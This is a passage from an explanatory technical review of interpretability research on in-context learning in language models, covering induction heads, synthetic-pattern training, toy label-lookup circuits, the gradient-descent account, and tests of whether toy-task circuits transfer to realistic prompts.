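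The letter and word-pair tasks are harder to match on accuracy. Llama-3-8B scores 80.4 per cent on centre-embedded letters with ten examples and 83.1 per cent on word pairs with five. Removing the induction heads lowers accuracy by 27.4 points on the letters and 11.0 points on the word pairs. This suggests that the letter task depends more on these heads, but the two tasks have similar accuracies before removal only because they use different numbers of examples.

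## What training on synthetic patterns shows

Researchers also train models on artificial patterns, either to strengthen a mechanism in a language model or to produce it in a model small enough to study closely. This lets them control what the model has to learn, which they can't do in experiments on models that are already trained. But a mechanism strengthened this way may contribute little to performance on few-shot prompts, and a small model may solve a toy task without components that a language model needs.

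### Adding copying practice to ordinary text

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training on extra induction examples might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *What Matters More for In-Context Learning under Matched Compute Budgets*, tested this with a method called Bi-Induct. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and mixed in snippets of random tokens. A forward snippet is 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A backward snippet repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a balanced variant of the training mix uses forward or backward snippets at random.

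At the start of training, half of the natural texts had a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

The researchers tested the models on 14 standard benchmarks, with three examples per prompt, and on 19 function-style probes from Todd and colleagues' collection, with ten per prompt. The probes include capitalizing a word and choosing the first of three items. The table gives average percentage scores and perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on unseen natural text (lower is better).

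| Training text | Probes, 0.13B | Probes, 0.5B | Probes, 1B | Benchmarks, 1B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 5.3 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 24.2 | 14.1 |
| With forward snippets | 4.1 | 7.8 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 14.9 |
| With backward snippets | 3.8 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 14.9 |
| With both kinds | 5.2 | 10.4 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 14.9 |

The benchmark scores hardly differ, but these models were too weak for the benchmarks to be very informative. The natural-only model with 1 billion parameters scored 27.7 per cent on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and 49.8 per cent on Winogrande, which has two options, both close to guessing. Its benchmark average was 24.3 per cent with one example and 24.2 with three, so extra examples gave it no measurable benefit for the snippets to increase.

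The probes are more informative at this size because the natural-only model improves from 9.8 per cent with one example to 20.0 per cent with ten. It beats all three mixed models by about five points. Nearly three quarters of its lead over the forward model comes from four probes: capitalizing a word, capitalizing its first letter, choosing the first of three items, and choosing the first of five.

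The lower scores may simply be because all three mixed models were trained on less natural text. They also predict such text slightly worse, by about 0.06 nats per token at 1 billion parameters and 0.17 to 0.18 at 0.13 billion. Practice at induction in particular probably didn't cause the lower scores. The backward model did about as badly on the probes as the forward one, even though the models learned almost nothing about backward copying from the backward snippets (no head in any model scored above about 0.04 for it).

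### A visible mechanism and one the model relies on

Sabry and Belz scored the heads on repeated spans of 500 random tokens and took the highest-scoring head in each layer. They counted how many of these heads showed any induction activity, and compared the natural-only model with the best mixed model of the same size. The count rose from three in the natural-only model to five in the mixed model at the smallest size, and from seven to eight at the middle size. At 1 billion parameters, it fell from twelve in the natural-only model to six in the forward model.

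The paper has appeared under two titles, and the abstracts describe this result differently. The abstract of *What Matters More* limits the increase to smaller models and notes that larger models trained only on natural data develop broader induction activity. The abstract of *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, the version listed by the ICLR 2026 conference, states that Bi-Induct "reliably increases induction-head activity", but the counts at 1 billion parameters don't support that wording. Both versions report the same main findings, but the ICLR abstract puts more weight on the general lesson that training can elicit a mechanism without making the model rely on it.

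Sabry and Belz also claim that the snippets make induction heads emerge earlier, but they took their measurements at the end of training. In the two smaller sizes, the heads were two or three layers lower in the mixed models, which doesn't show how soon the heads formed.

Adding more snippets didn't always produce more induction heads either. For the smallest models, the researchers put a snippet before 25, 50 or 100 per cent of training texts. Two heads scored above 0.5 without snippets, compared with three when forward snippets preceded 25 or 50 per cent of texts and one when they preceded all of them. Perplexity rose from 21.8 without snippets to 31.4 at 100 per cent.

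To test whether the models relied on these heads, Sabry and Belz replaced the outputs of the most induction-like heads with zeros and repeated the probes. The table gives the change as a percentage of each model's score. The figures in brackets give the change after removing random heads instead.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
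| With forward snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With backward snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both kinds | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

The natural-only model lost the largest share of its score at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text makes the model depend on a few heads, while training on snippets spreads the computation over heads that can replace one another.

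The evidence for this difference is weaker than the first column of figures suggests. The natural-only model with 0.13 billion parameters scored 5.3 per cent on the probes, so its 22.6 per cent loss is only about 1.2 points. Removing random heads raised its score by about 0.9 points. Shuffling the labels in the examples didn't lower its score, so it was not learning the tasks from the examples. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order. The natural-only model then loses 10.4 per cent, less than the balanced model (12.5) or the forward one (14.1).

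At 1 billion parameters, the natural-only model still loses the most after this correction, 15.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 to 13.6 per cent for the others. But the ablation also removed more induction heads from it. The paper describes the removed heads as the top 2 per cent in each layer, with a minimum of one. These models have at most 24 heads per layer, so the rule selects one head per layer, or 30 in the largest models. Twelve of those 30 showed induction activity in the natural-only model, compared with six in the forward model. The forward model may have lost less simply because fewer of its removed heads were doing induction.

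Removing two or three heads per layer would help test whether other heads compensate for the removed ones. If they do, the mixed models' scores should fall sharply once those heads are removed too. Keeping the function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did, would also help, because some of the removed heads may matter for reasons other than induction.

Training on random tokens can raise a head's copying score without training the model to use that head on a capitalization task. A model with several interchangeable heads may also do as well as one that depends on a single head, so reliance on a head isn't a measure of performance. Sabry and Belz argue that better few-shot learning requires heads that the model can't do without, but their experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of having more natural text.

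### Growing the lookup circuit from scratch

After tracing a circuit in pretrained models, Gao and Gao trained a tiny model on the task alone to see which parts of the circuit would appear. The tiny model has four layers, eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the pretrained models.

An artificial version of sentence classification uses 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. A sentence is three words that have exactly one class in common, so no single word determines the class. Each prompt has two to six labelled sentences and a final sentence without a label. The meanings of the 32 possible labels change with every prompt. The model can therefore learn during training which words belong together, but must infer from each prompt's examples which label goes with which class.

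In the first training set, labels repeated in half the prompts and were all different in the other half. In the second, labels always repeated. The researchers trained three models on each set, starting from different random weights. All six learned the task abruptly, somewhere between 8,000 and 30,000 steps, and ended with margins near 10 nats.

These six models had developed the central parts of the circuit. Swapping the contents of the residual stream at a label token moved the answer by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer acted as readers. But none of the models had a gate, the mechanism in pretrained models that keeps readers from retrieving labels until one has repeated. They answered prompts with and without a repeated label equally well. A direction in the residual stream chosen to distinguish the two kinds of prompt classified new ones correctly only 45 to 62 per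 cent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

In these models' training data, the right answer was always the label of the example with the matching class, even when every label was different, so training never penalized the models for retrieving it. In ordinary text, a list of items with different words after them often follows no rule that would predict the next word. Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have a gate for this reason.

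The researchers tested the explanation with a third training set. Half of its prompts had repeated labels and worked as before. In the other half, no label repeated and the right answer was a random label that had not appeared in the prompt, so retrieval was always wrong. Four of the five models trained on this set learned the task, and all four treated the two kinds of prompt very differently. The table shows their margins in nats, where a positive margin means that the model prefers the matching label to the other labels in the prompt. The last two columns show the effect of pushing the residual stream along the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, with the effect of a random push in brackets.

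| Model | Labels all different | Labels repeat | Repeating labels, pushed towards "different" | Different labels, pushed towards "repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 (1.5) |
| B | 2.3 | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 8.0 (1.8) |
| C | 2.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 4.0 (0.9) |
| D | 2.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.9 (1.9) |

The direction now identified the kind of prompt in 81 to 100 per cent of new cases. All four models show the behaviour and this signal, but the causal evidence is less uniform. Gao and Gao count a push as effective if it moves the margin over 3 nats further than a random push does. The push closes the gate in model A, opens it in model C, and does both in model B. It never reaches the threshold in model D, perhaps because that model was trained for only half as many steps as the others. The direction is evidently only part of the signal.

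The gate also doesn't fully suppress retrieval. On prompts where training never rewarded retrieval, the models still gave the matching label a log-probability about 2 nats higher than the other labels in the prompt, making it roughly six to ten times as likely.

Studying only the first six models would have given an accurate account of how a transformer can look up labels, but no evidence that pretrained models contain a gate. The toy task didn't include prompts that appear to contain a usable rule but don't. Training on a toy task favours only the parts that help with its data, so a toy model can show that certain parts are enough for the task, but not that a language model has no others.

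The number of reader heads differs for a similar reason. One or two can produce the whole answer in the tiny model, while Qwen3-4B uses about ninety. Removing a single reader head would therefore affect the tiny model much more than Qwen3-4B.

The third training set shows that penalizing retrieval is sufficient to produce a gate in this small model. It doesn't establish that the same pressure produced the gates in pretrained models, because nobody has changed their training data in the same way. Saved copies of OLMo-2 models from different points in training provide some indirect evidence. After 42 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a label on only 17 per cent of prompts without repeats. It began to favour the right label on such prompts only later, by 630 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model also learned to withhold labels, but never learned to match classes. Both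 models therefore withheld labels when they couldn't yet choose the right one and retrieving a label would often have been a mistake. This fits the idea that penalizing retrieval produces gates, though Gao and Gao used only thirty prompts at each point in training.

### Regression and the gradient-descent account

Older work with small transformers led to a much more ambitious claim, that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train a model's weights. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on prompts made of numbers instead of words. Each prompt lists several inputs, each followed by the value of a function at that input, and ends with a new input. The function changes from prompt to prompt. For linear functions, the trained models predicted the function's value at the new input about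 as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) asked how the models do this. Both gave constructions in which a transformer's layers carry out gradient descent, and compared them with trained models. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose the task is to find weights w such that w·xᵢ = yᵢ for each example. The squared error is

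L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

An attention head without the softmax can compute exactly this sum. The query is x, the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, and each example's attention weight is the product xᵢ·x. Later layers can take further steps. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and η is 0.1, the first step gives w = 1 and the second gives w = 1.5, approaching the correct value of 2.

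Trained models often came close to such constructions, but they could also resemble methods other than gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues found that the regression method a model resembled depended on its number of layers and the amount of noise in the data.

The same sum also describes a lookup that compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' answers, giving more weight to similar examples, much as readers do when they compare classes and copy labels. After a single step from zero, the computation can be described as either gradient descent or a lookup. The two differ from the second step on, when the update depends on how far the current prediction misses each example. Showing that a language model does more than look up labels would require evidence of this kind of error correction.

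### The dispute over language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended the claim to pretrained models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, based on the similarity between attention and a gradient step, and reported that examples in a prompt change a GPT model's behaviour in much the same way as training on those examples does.

The main critique is by Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They object that the regression studies trained models directly on in-context learning, whereas language models acquire the ability from predicting text. They also object that the weights in the constructions don't resemble those of real language models. When they compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent on the same examples in LLaMA-7B, the two methods changed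 the model's output probabilities differently and were affected differently by the order of the examples. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis and don't claim to have refuted it.

*In-Context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) found that similarity scores between in-context learning and gradient descent were comparable in trained models and in untrained ones, which can't learn in context. A high score is therefore poor evidence for a shared mechanism. The two processes also differ in that a layer processing a prompt can use only what lower layers have computed, while ordinary gradient descent carries error signals from the output down to every layer. A modified form of gradient descent that respects this limit resembled in-context learning more closely, so a weaker version of the claim that the two share a mechanism may still hold.

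A later defence of the idea that prompts act like weight updates is *Learning without Training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that adding examples to a prompt changes the attention output from a to a + d, and that the MLP's first matrix is W. Then

W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²) a.

The examples affect this product as a change to the matrix would. But the identity holds for any d, including one produced by irrelevant text, so it shows only that a prompt can always be described as a change to the weights. Further evidence is needed to show that the change reduces the error on the examples, as a gradient step should.

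In the pretrained models they studied, Gao and Gao found "no step that resembles fitting a rule or taking a gradient step". The circuit they found stores a class at each label and looks it up at the end. Reordering twelve examples left the average margin unchanged, but on half of the prompts the margin moved by more than a nat. Gradient descent on all the examples at once would give the same answer in any order, although gradient descent on one example at a time might not.

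Their evidence covers two-way classification of short sentences, where one round of lookup is enough. This is a good reason not to apply the regression results to ordinary few-shot classification, but it doesn't settle what language models do on tasks that require fitting a numerical relation.

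## How to test whether a toy-task circuit works on realistic prompts

After finding a circuit with letter patterns or random tokens, researchers still need to test whether the model also uses it on realistic prompts, such as film reviews. The table lists four ways to do this, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
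| Overlap | Finds a circuit on each kind of prompt and counts the components they share | Much more sharing than between unrelated tasks | No more sharing than between unrelated tasks |
| Removal | Removes the toy circuit while the model answers realistic prompts | More damage than from matched random sets or another task's circuit | No more damage than from those sets |
| Isolation | Keeps only the toy circuit working on realistic prompts | It does about as well as a circuit found on those prompts | It does no better than an unrelated task's circuit |
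| Patching | Copies the circuit's activations from toy prompts into realistic ones, and back | The answer changes as the copied information predicts | The answer stays the same, although activations from another realistic prompt change it |

Most of the transfer studies below used tasks without worked examples, such as grammatical agreement. They show how well circuits carry over between kinds of prompt, but few of their results apply directly to few-shot prompting.

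### Overlap between circuits

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 heads each that share 10 score 10/30, or about 0.33.

Circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily. Li and Subramani found that even the circuits for addition and for school science questions shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six of their tasks had 14 of the model's 28 MLPs in common, but only three of its 672 attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the start of the text, as an attention sink does, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

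General-purpose MLPs therefore cause much of the problem, and circuits made only of heads are less affected. Li and Subramani recount a finding by Merullo and colleagues (2024) about two circuits in GPT-2 Medium. The circuit for completing a sentence with the right name shares 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. MLPs can't explain that figure, which counts only heads, though a few general-purpose heads might explain part of it.

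Low overlap is also hard to interpret because a search can return different circuits for the same computation. The preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and varies only how common the tokens are. The task is to continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers sorted the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

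Circuits from different token-frequency bands contained different connections, and rarer tokens produced larger circuits. Yet connections found in only one band also improved copying in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different connections. The search removes connections one by one, so when several can do the same job, small differences in the input determine which ones remain.

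Tests that find no difference in function might be too weak to detect one. To rule this out, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. The same tests found differences in both structure and function. The two rules resemble levels one and four of the scale of realism, so the method can detect at least a simple version of the difference between those levels.

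A graded measure avoids having to decide which components belong to a circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared the importance of all 79,000 or so connections in Gemma 2-2B across 64 kinds of addition problem. The problems differed in the number of digits in each operand, and every prompt included three worked examples. All 64 kinds form one group if a rank correlation of 0.4 counts as a match, but they split into about five groups if the threshold is 0.6.

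Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed by more than 20 per cent between some pairs that differ only in the order of the two lengths, so the groups correspond to something in the model's behaviour. But the number of groups depends on the threshold, and a comparison of toy and realistic prompts would need a reference value, such as the correlation between two samples of the same kind of prompt.

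The overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether either works on the other's prompts. In a 2026 preprint, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao examined 136 pairs of circuits found on variants of the same task. The median overlap was 0.54 when each circuit worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

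### Removing the circuit from realistic prompts

Crosbie and Shutova ran the removal test on benchmarks, and Yin and Steinhardt ran it on simpler tasks with real words. The closest test for ordinary prose removes induction heads and measures the difference in token loss, but it doesn't settle whether few-shot prompts depend on the same circuit.

Dividing the circuit before removing it would make the results easier to interpret. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, then removed each part separately. On five of their six tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing those exclusive to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced the models' accuracy by 95 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the other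 tasks.

The same split would work for letter patterns and film reviews. If the shared heads matter for both tasks but not for an unrelated one such as addition, part of the toy circuit probably transfers. If they matter just as much for addition, the model probably needs them for almost any task.

If removing heads doesn't hurt performance, they may be irrelevant, or other heads may be compensating for them. In the preprint *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched twice to find such backups. Their task is to predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a noun like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with one like "storm".

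Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections almost eliminated this distinction in all four models, and removing other groups of 20 did no comparable damage. The researchers then deleted the entire circuit, searched the rest of the model for a substitute, and found no strong one. A second search would be even more useful when removing the circuit does no harm. If it found heads that matter only once the toy circuit is removed, the circuit could still contribute to the intact model's performance.

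### Keeping only the circuit

The isolation test is stricter, because the circuit has to produce the right answer while the rest of the model receives uninformative activations. Rai and colleagues ran it between tasks, keeping 5 per cent of the model's connections each time. One of their tasks, sequence completion, is close to level one. The prompt repeats a list of names, as in "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam", and the model has to continue with "Rachel". Another task, entity binding, uses lists such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and the model has to complete a sentence about what box D contains.

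The table gives faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit disabled. The sequence-completion circuit scores 0.74 on its own task.

| Test task | Sequence-completion circuit | Test task's own circuit | Circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | −0.12 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.27 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
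| Addition | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The copying circuit does not help with entity binding, although both tasks require finding something earlier in the prompt. One likely reason is that the answer, "key", comes before "box D", so a head that copies whatever followed the earlier "D" would copy a comma.

The circuit scores highest on addition, at 0.55, which is surprising because "10 + 50 =" contains nothing to copy. Some of that score probably comes from components that many tasks need, and it falls to 0.28 with a cruder method of finding circuits. A middling score on film reviews would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses the toy circuit for them. The researcher should also test circuits from unrelated tasks for comparison.

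The last column of the table shows that a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks works well on both, even when neither task's own circuit works on the other. Good performance on both tasks is therefore not evidence that they depend on the same circuit. For the mixture of entity binding and sequence completion, the circuit is largely the two separate circuits combined. Of its connections, 32 per cent appear in both separate circuits, 46 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 18 per cent only in the sequence-completion circuit.

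The mixture need not be equal either. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scores −0.47 on name completion. Once name-completion prompts make up 30 per cent of the data used to find the circuit, it performs 88 per cent as well on them as their own circuit does. Searching for a circuit on a mixture of letter patterns and reviews, and finding one that is faithful to both, would therefore not show that the two share a mechanism. (With the cruder search method, the effect is absent in two of nine mixtures. In one of these, the two separate circuits already worked partly on each other's task.)

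Even small changes to a task can stop a circuit from transferring. Among the 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred in both directions. Replacing people's names with labels such as "Person X", which resembles replacing natural words with arbitrary symbols, prevented transfer in both directions.

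One-way transfer was the most common result, so researchers need to run the isolation test in both directions. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers did not handle sums of three. Similarly, a circuit found on film reviews might handle letter patterns while the letter-pattern circuit fails on reviews. In that case, the toy circuit could be part of what the model uses for reviews, but not all of it.

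Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions, the method largely separated the two variants without using labels. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from a random split. The method could help detect a sharp difference between toy and realistic prompts, but it would probably miss a partial one.

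### Changing the prompts and the answers

Moving from letter patterns to film reviews changes the example text and usually the labels too. Punzo and colleagues tested such changes separately and together. For new prompts, they used sentences such as "Amanda was respected by some" from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical test items. For new answers, they replaced common nouns with the names of people and things. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the original circuit on its own, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

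| Model | New prompts | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

Three of the four circuits worked fairly well on new prompts, and all four worked on new answers. None worked when the prompts and answers were both new, although the full models still did well. Qwen's circuit was the only one to fail on new prompts alone. It was also by far the smallest, with 1.74 per cent of the model's connections, compared with 7 to 13 per cent for the others.

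A toy circuit could therefore pass tests with natural sentences and arbitrary labels, and with letter patterns and natural labels, yet still fail on an ordinary benchmark, so prompts that combine natural sentences with natural labels need a separate test.

Despite their very low scores, the circuits may still carry some information about the difference between people and things. The measure compares the average logit of many animate answers with that of many inanimate ones. If keeping only the circuit raises the logit of every inanimate name by the same amount, the model can choose the wrong class almost every time even though the verb still shifts the logits in the right direction. GPT-2's 5 per cent looks more like the result of such a bias than of guessing. Comparing the margins of two contrasting prompts would remove any constant bias, but the BLiMP prompts don't come in matched pairs.

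The faithfulness scores don't resolve this, since the paper prints the same four values for new prompts alone and for new prompts and new answers together. It reports circuit overlap only for new answers with the original prompts. When the researchers searched again in that setting, the new circuits had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.4 to 0.7 with the old ones.

### Patching between prompts

Patching can show whether heads carry the same information on toy and realistic prompts, in a form the rest of the model can use on both. In the clearest success so far, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B chooses between singular and plural verbs (*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, preprint). They found their circuit using templates such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are".

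The circuit has three parts:

1. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns.
2. One attention head in layer 13 carries the number of the subject to the end of the phrase.
3. Eight neurons in later layers raise or lower the probability of singular and plural verbs.

To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the circuit's activations on one sentence with those from its counterpart of the opposite number. They scored the result as

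sufficiency = (G₁ − G₁*) / (G₁ − G₂).

Here G₁ is the margin for the first sentence's verb over the other verb, G₂ is the same margin on the second sentence, and G₁* is the margin on the first sentence after the replacement. On the original templates, G₁ was 3.48 nats, G₂ was −3.48 and G₁* was −2.30. Replacing 19 components therefore lowered the margin by 5.78 nats, compared with 6.96 for changing the subject itself, which gives a sufficiency of 83 per cent.

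The next test used 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each paired with a copy in which the subject was switched between singular and plural. Sufficiency was 82 per cent, almost the same as on the templates. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 73 per cent of the margin, compared with 78 per cent on the templates. The circuit also worked with new subjects and new verbs.

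Adding an adverb after the last noun, as in "The key to the cabinet probably", reduced the circuit's sufficiency to 42 per cent. The margin dropped from 3.70 nats to 0.56 but stayed positive, so the model still slightly preferred the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the later neurons are specific to predictions made directly after a noun phrase. The adverb changes where the model has to use the information, while the WikiText test mostly changes the words around it. A few-shot circuit might be similarly sensitive to a new line of instructions between the question and the answer.

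The researchers also copied activations between templates with different structures. Activations from sentences with longer phrases or relative clauses worked well in simple sentences, with a sufficiency of 85 to 93 per cent. Activations from simple sentences worked less well in the more complex ones, with a sufficiency of 53 to 59 per cent. This difference is a reason to run patching tests in both directions.

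The WikiText experiment shows that the circuit found on templates works in natural text, but the replacement activations came from an edited version of the same natural sentence, not from a template. None of the few-shot studies described so far copy activations from a letter pattern into a benchmark prompt either. Wessel's patches between prompts with different tokens come close, but both prompts were artificial.

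The choice of heads to patch matters in such an experiment. In the last layers, a head's output may contain little more than the answer, "Foo", so copying it would make the model output "Foo" regardless of which task produced it. To test whether the earlier steps are the same, the researcher has to patch earlier heads and check that later heads respond as they would to activations from another realistic prompt.

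### Telling a failed transfer from noise

Statistical tests can make each of these comparisons more precise. Li and Subramani note that Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed tests of whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal (containing nothing superfluous). According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency. Minimality is a doubtful requirement for few-shot circuits, because when about ninety heads do similar work, a test of whether each one is indispensable could reject them all.

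A simpler test of necessity compares the damage from ablating the toy circuit with the damage from ablating each of 100 matched random sets of components. If the toy circuit were just another random set drawn the same way, it would have only a 1 in 101 chance of causing the most damage.

For transfer, Rai and colleagues estimate how much a faithfulness score would vary by chance:

1. From a variant's 200 test prompts, they draw two random samples with replacement and calculate the circuit's faithfulness on each.
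2. They do this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores as the noise floor.
3. They count a transfer as failed only if the borrowed circuit scores lower than the target's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. The researchers left out one further comparison, where the floor was about 122 points because the model scored almost the same with and without the circuit's contribution.

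This procedure accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation in the circuit search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that repeated searches on the same task can return different circuits, so some of the 86 one-way transfers might be due to chance in the search. A fairer baseline would be to find two circuits from separate samples of the same variant and test how well each replaces the other.

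An isolation test is also easier to pass if the researcher keeps every outgoing connection from the selected components, rather than only the connections that the search selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Studies that identify whole heads usually have to do something similar, so passing the test is less impressive for a set of heads than for a set of specific connections.

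### A decisive experiment

No study has run all four tests on the same few-shot tasks in the same model. One experiment could run them all by testing each of the five levels of realism with 1, 2, 4, 10 and 50 shots. Llama-3-8B would suit this experiment because much of the earlier evidence comes from it. SUBJ is a suitable benchmark because the model gains 22 points from ten examples with the original labels and also stays above chance when the labels are "Foo" and "Bar".

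| Level | Task | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random sequence, with each earlier repetition counting as one shot | Next token in the sequence over another token from it |
| 2 | Letter patterns labelled "Foo" or "Bar" | Right label over the other |
| 3 | SUBJ sentences labelled "Foo" or "Bar" | Right label over the other |
| 4 | Countries and their capitals | Right capital over another country's capital |
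| 5 | The same SUBJ sentences with their original labels | Right label over the other |

The procedure would be:

1. Publish the predictions and the thresholds for judging them.
2. Split the sentences, countries, letters and random tokens into two halves, so that no item used to choose heads appears in a test prompt.
3. On the first half, score every head at each level with the same patching test: copy the head's output from an intact ten-shot prompt into one with shuffled answers, and measure how much the margin recovers. Take the top 20 heads at level two as the toy heads, and the top 20 at each level as that level's local heads.
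4. On the second half, measure the margin in all 25 combinations of level and shot count with the full model, without the toy heads and without the local heads.
5. Repeat the removal with 100 random sets matched in number and layer, and with 20 heads chosen on an unrelated task such as verb agreement. Use averages over matched prompts as replacements throughout.
6. Run the isolation and patching tests with ten shots.

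Scoring heads by patching in their activations from intact prompts can find heads that can replace one another, which removing one head at a time would miss. But this score closely resembles the function vector score, so the experiment should also test the 20 heads with the highest induction scores. Another run that leaves the top function vector heads intact would show whether Crosbie and Shutova's results depend on those heads.

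The main result would be a ratio based on stress, the extra damage from removing a set of heads compared with matched random sets:

transfer ratio = stress(toy heads, task) / stress(local heads, task).

Suppose that removing the local heads lowers the margin by 1.1 nats, removing the toy heads lowers it by 0.6, and removing random heads lowers it by 0.1. The ratio is then (0.6 − 0.1)/(1.1 − 0.1), or 0.5. At level two it is 1 by definition. For the other levels, the drop measured on prompts without examples should first be subtracted from both numbers, so that the ratio reflects the use of examples rather than the ability to read the question. The ratio is meaningless for combinations in which examples don't help or the local heads matter no more than random ones.

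If the effect of a removal varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat, 400 prompts per combination would give a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.1 nats. With all the controls, the removal tests would take about a million runs of the model. That is a lot of computation for the fifty-shot prompts, but feasible for a model of this size.

For the patching test, the letter patterns would need the same labels as the SUBJ sentences. The researcher would copy the toy heads' outputs from a letter prompt whose answer is "subjective" into a sentence prompt whose answer is "objective". As a control, the researcher would repeat this with a letter prompt whose answer is also "objective". Copying the same heads' outputs from a sentence prompt whose answer is "subjective" would show how large an effect to expect.

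The thresholds in the next table are judgement calls, but they need to be fixed in advance. A result should count only if its whole 95 per cent interval lies within the stated range.

| Measurement at levels 3 to 5 | Toy circuit is sufficient | Toy circuit is partial | Toy circuit is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | Above 0.8 at every level | 0.2 to 0.8, or high at some levels and low at others | Below 0.2 at every level |
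| Toy heads kept alone | At least 80% of the margin that local heads recover | Less than that, but more than verb-agreement heads recover | No more than verb-agreement heads recover |
| Patching from letter prompts | Moves the answer about as far as patching from sentence prompts | Moves it part of the way | Moves it no further than patching random heads |
| Stress as shots increase | Toy and local heads change together | They change together up to some number of shots, then separate | Toy heads stay near zero while local heads change |

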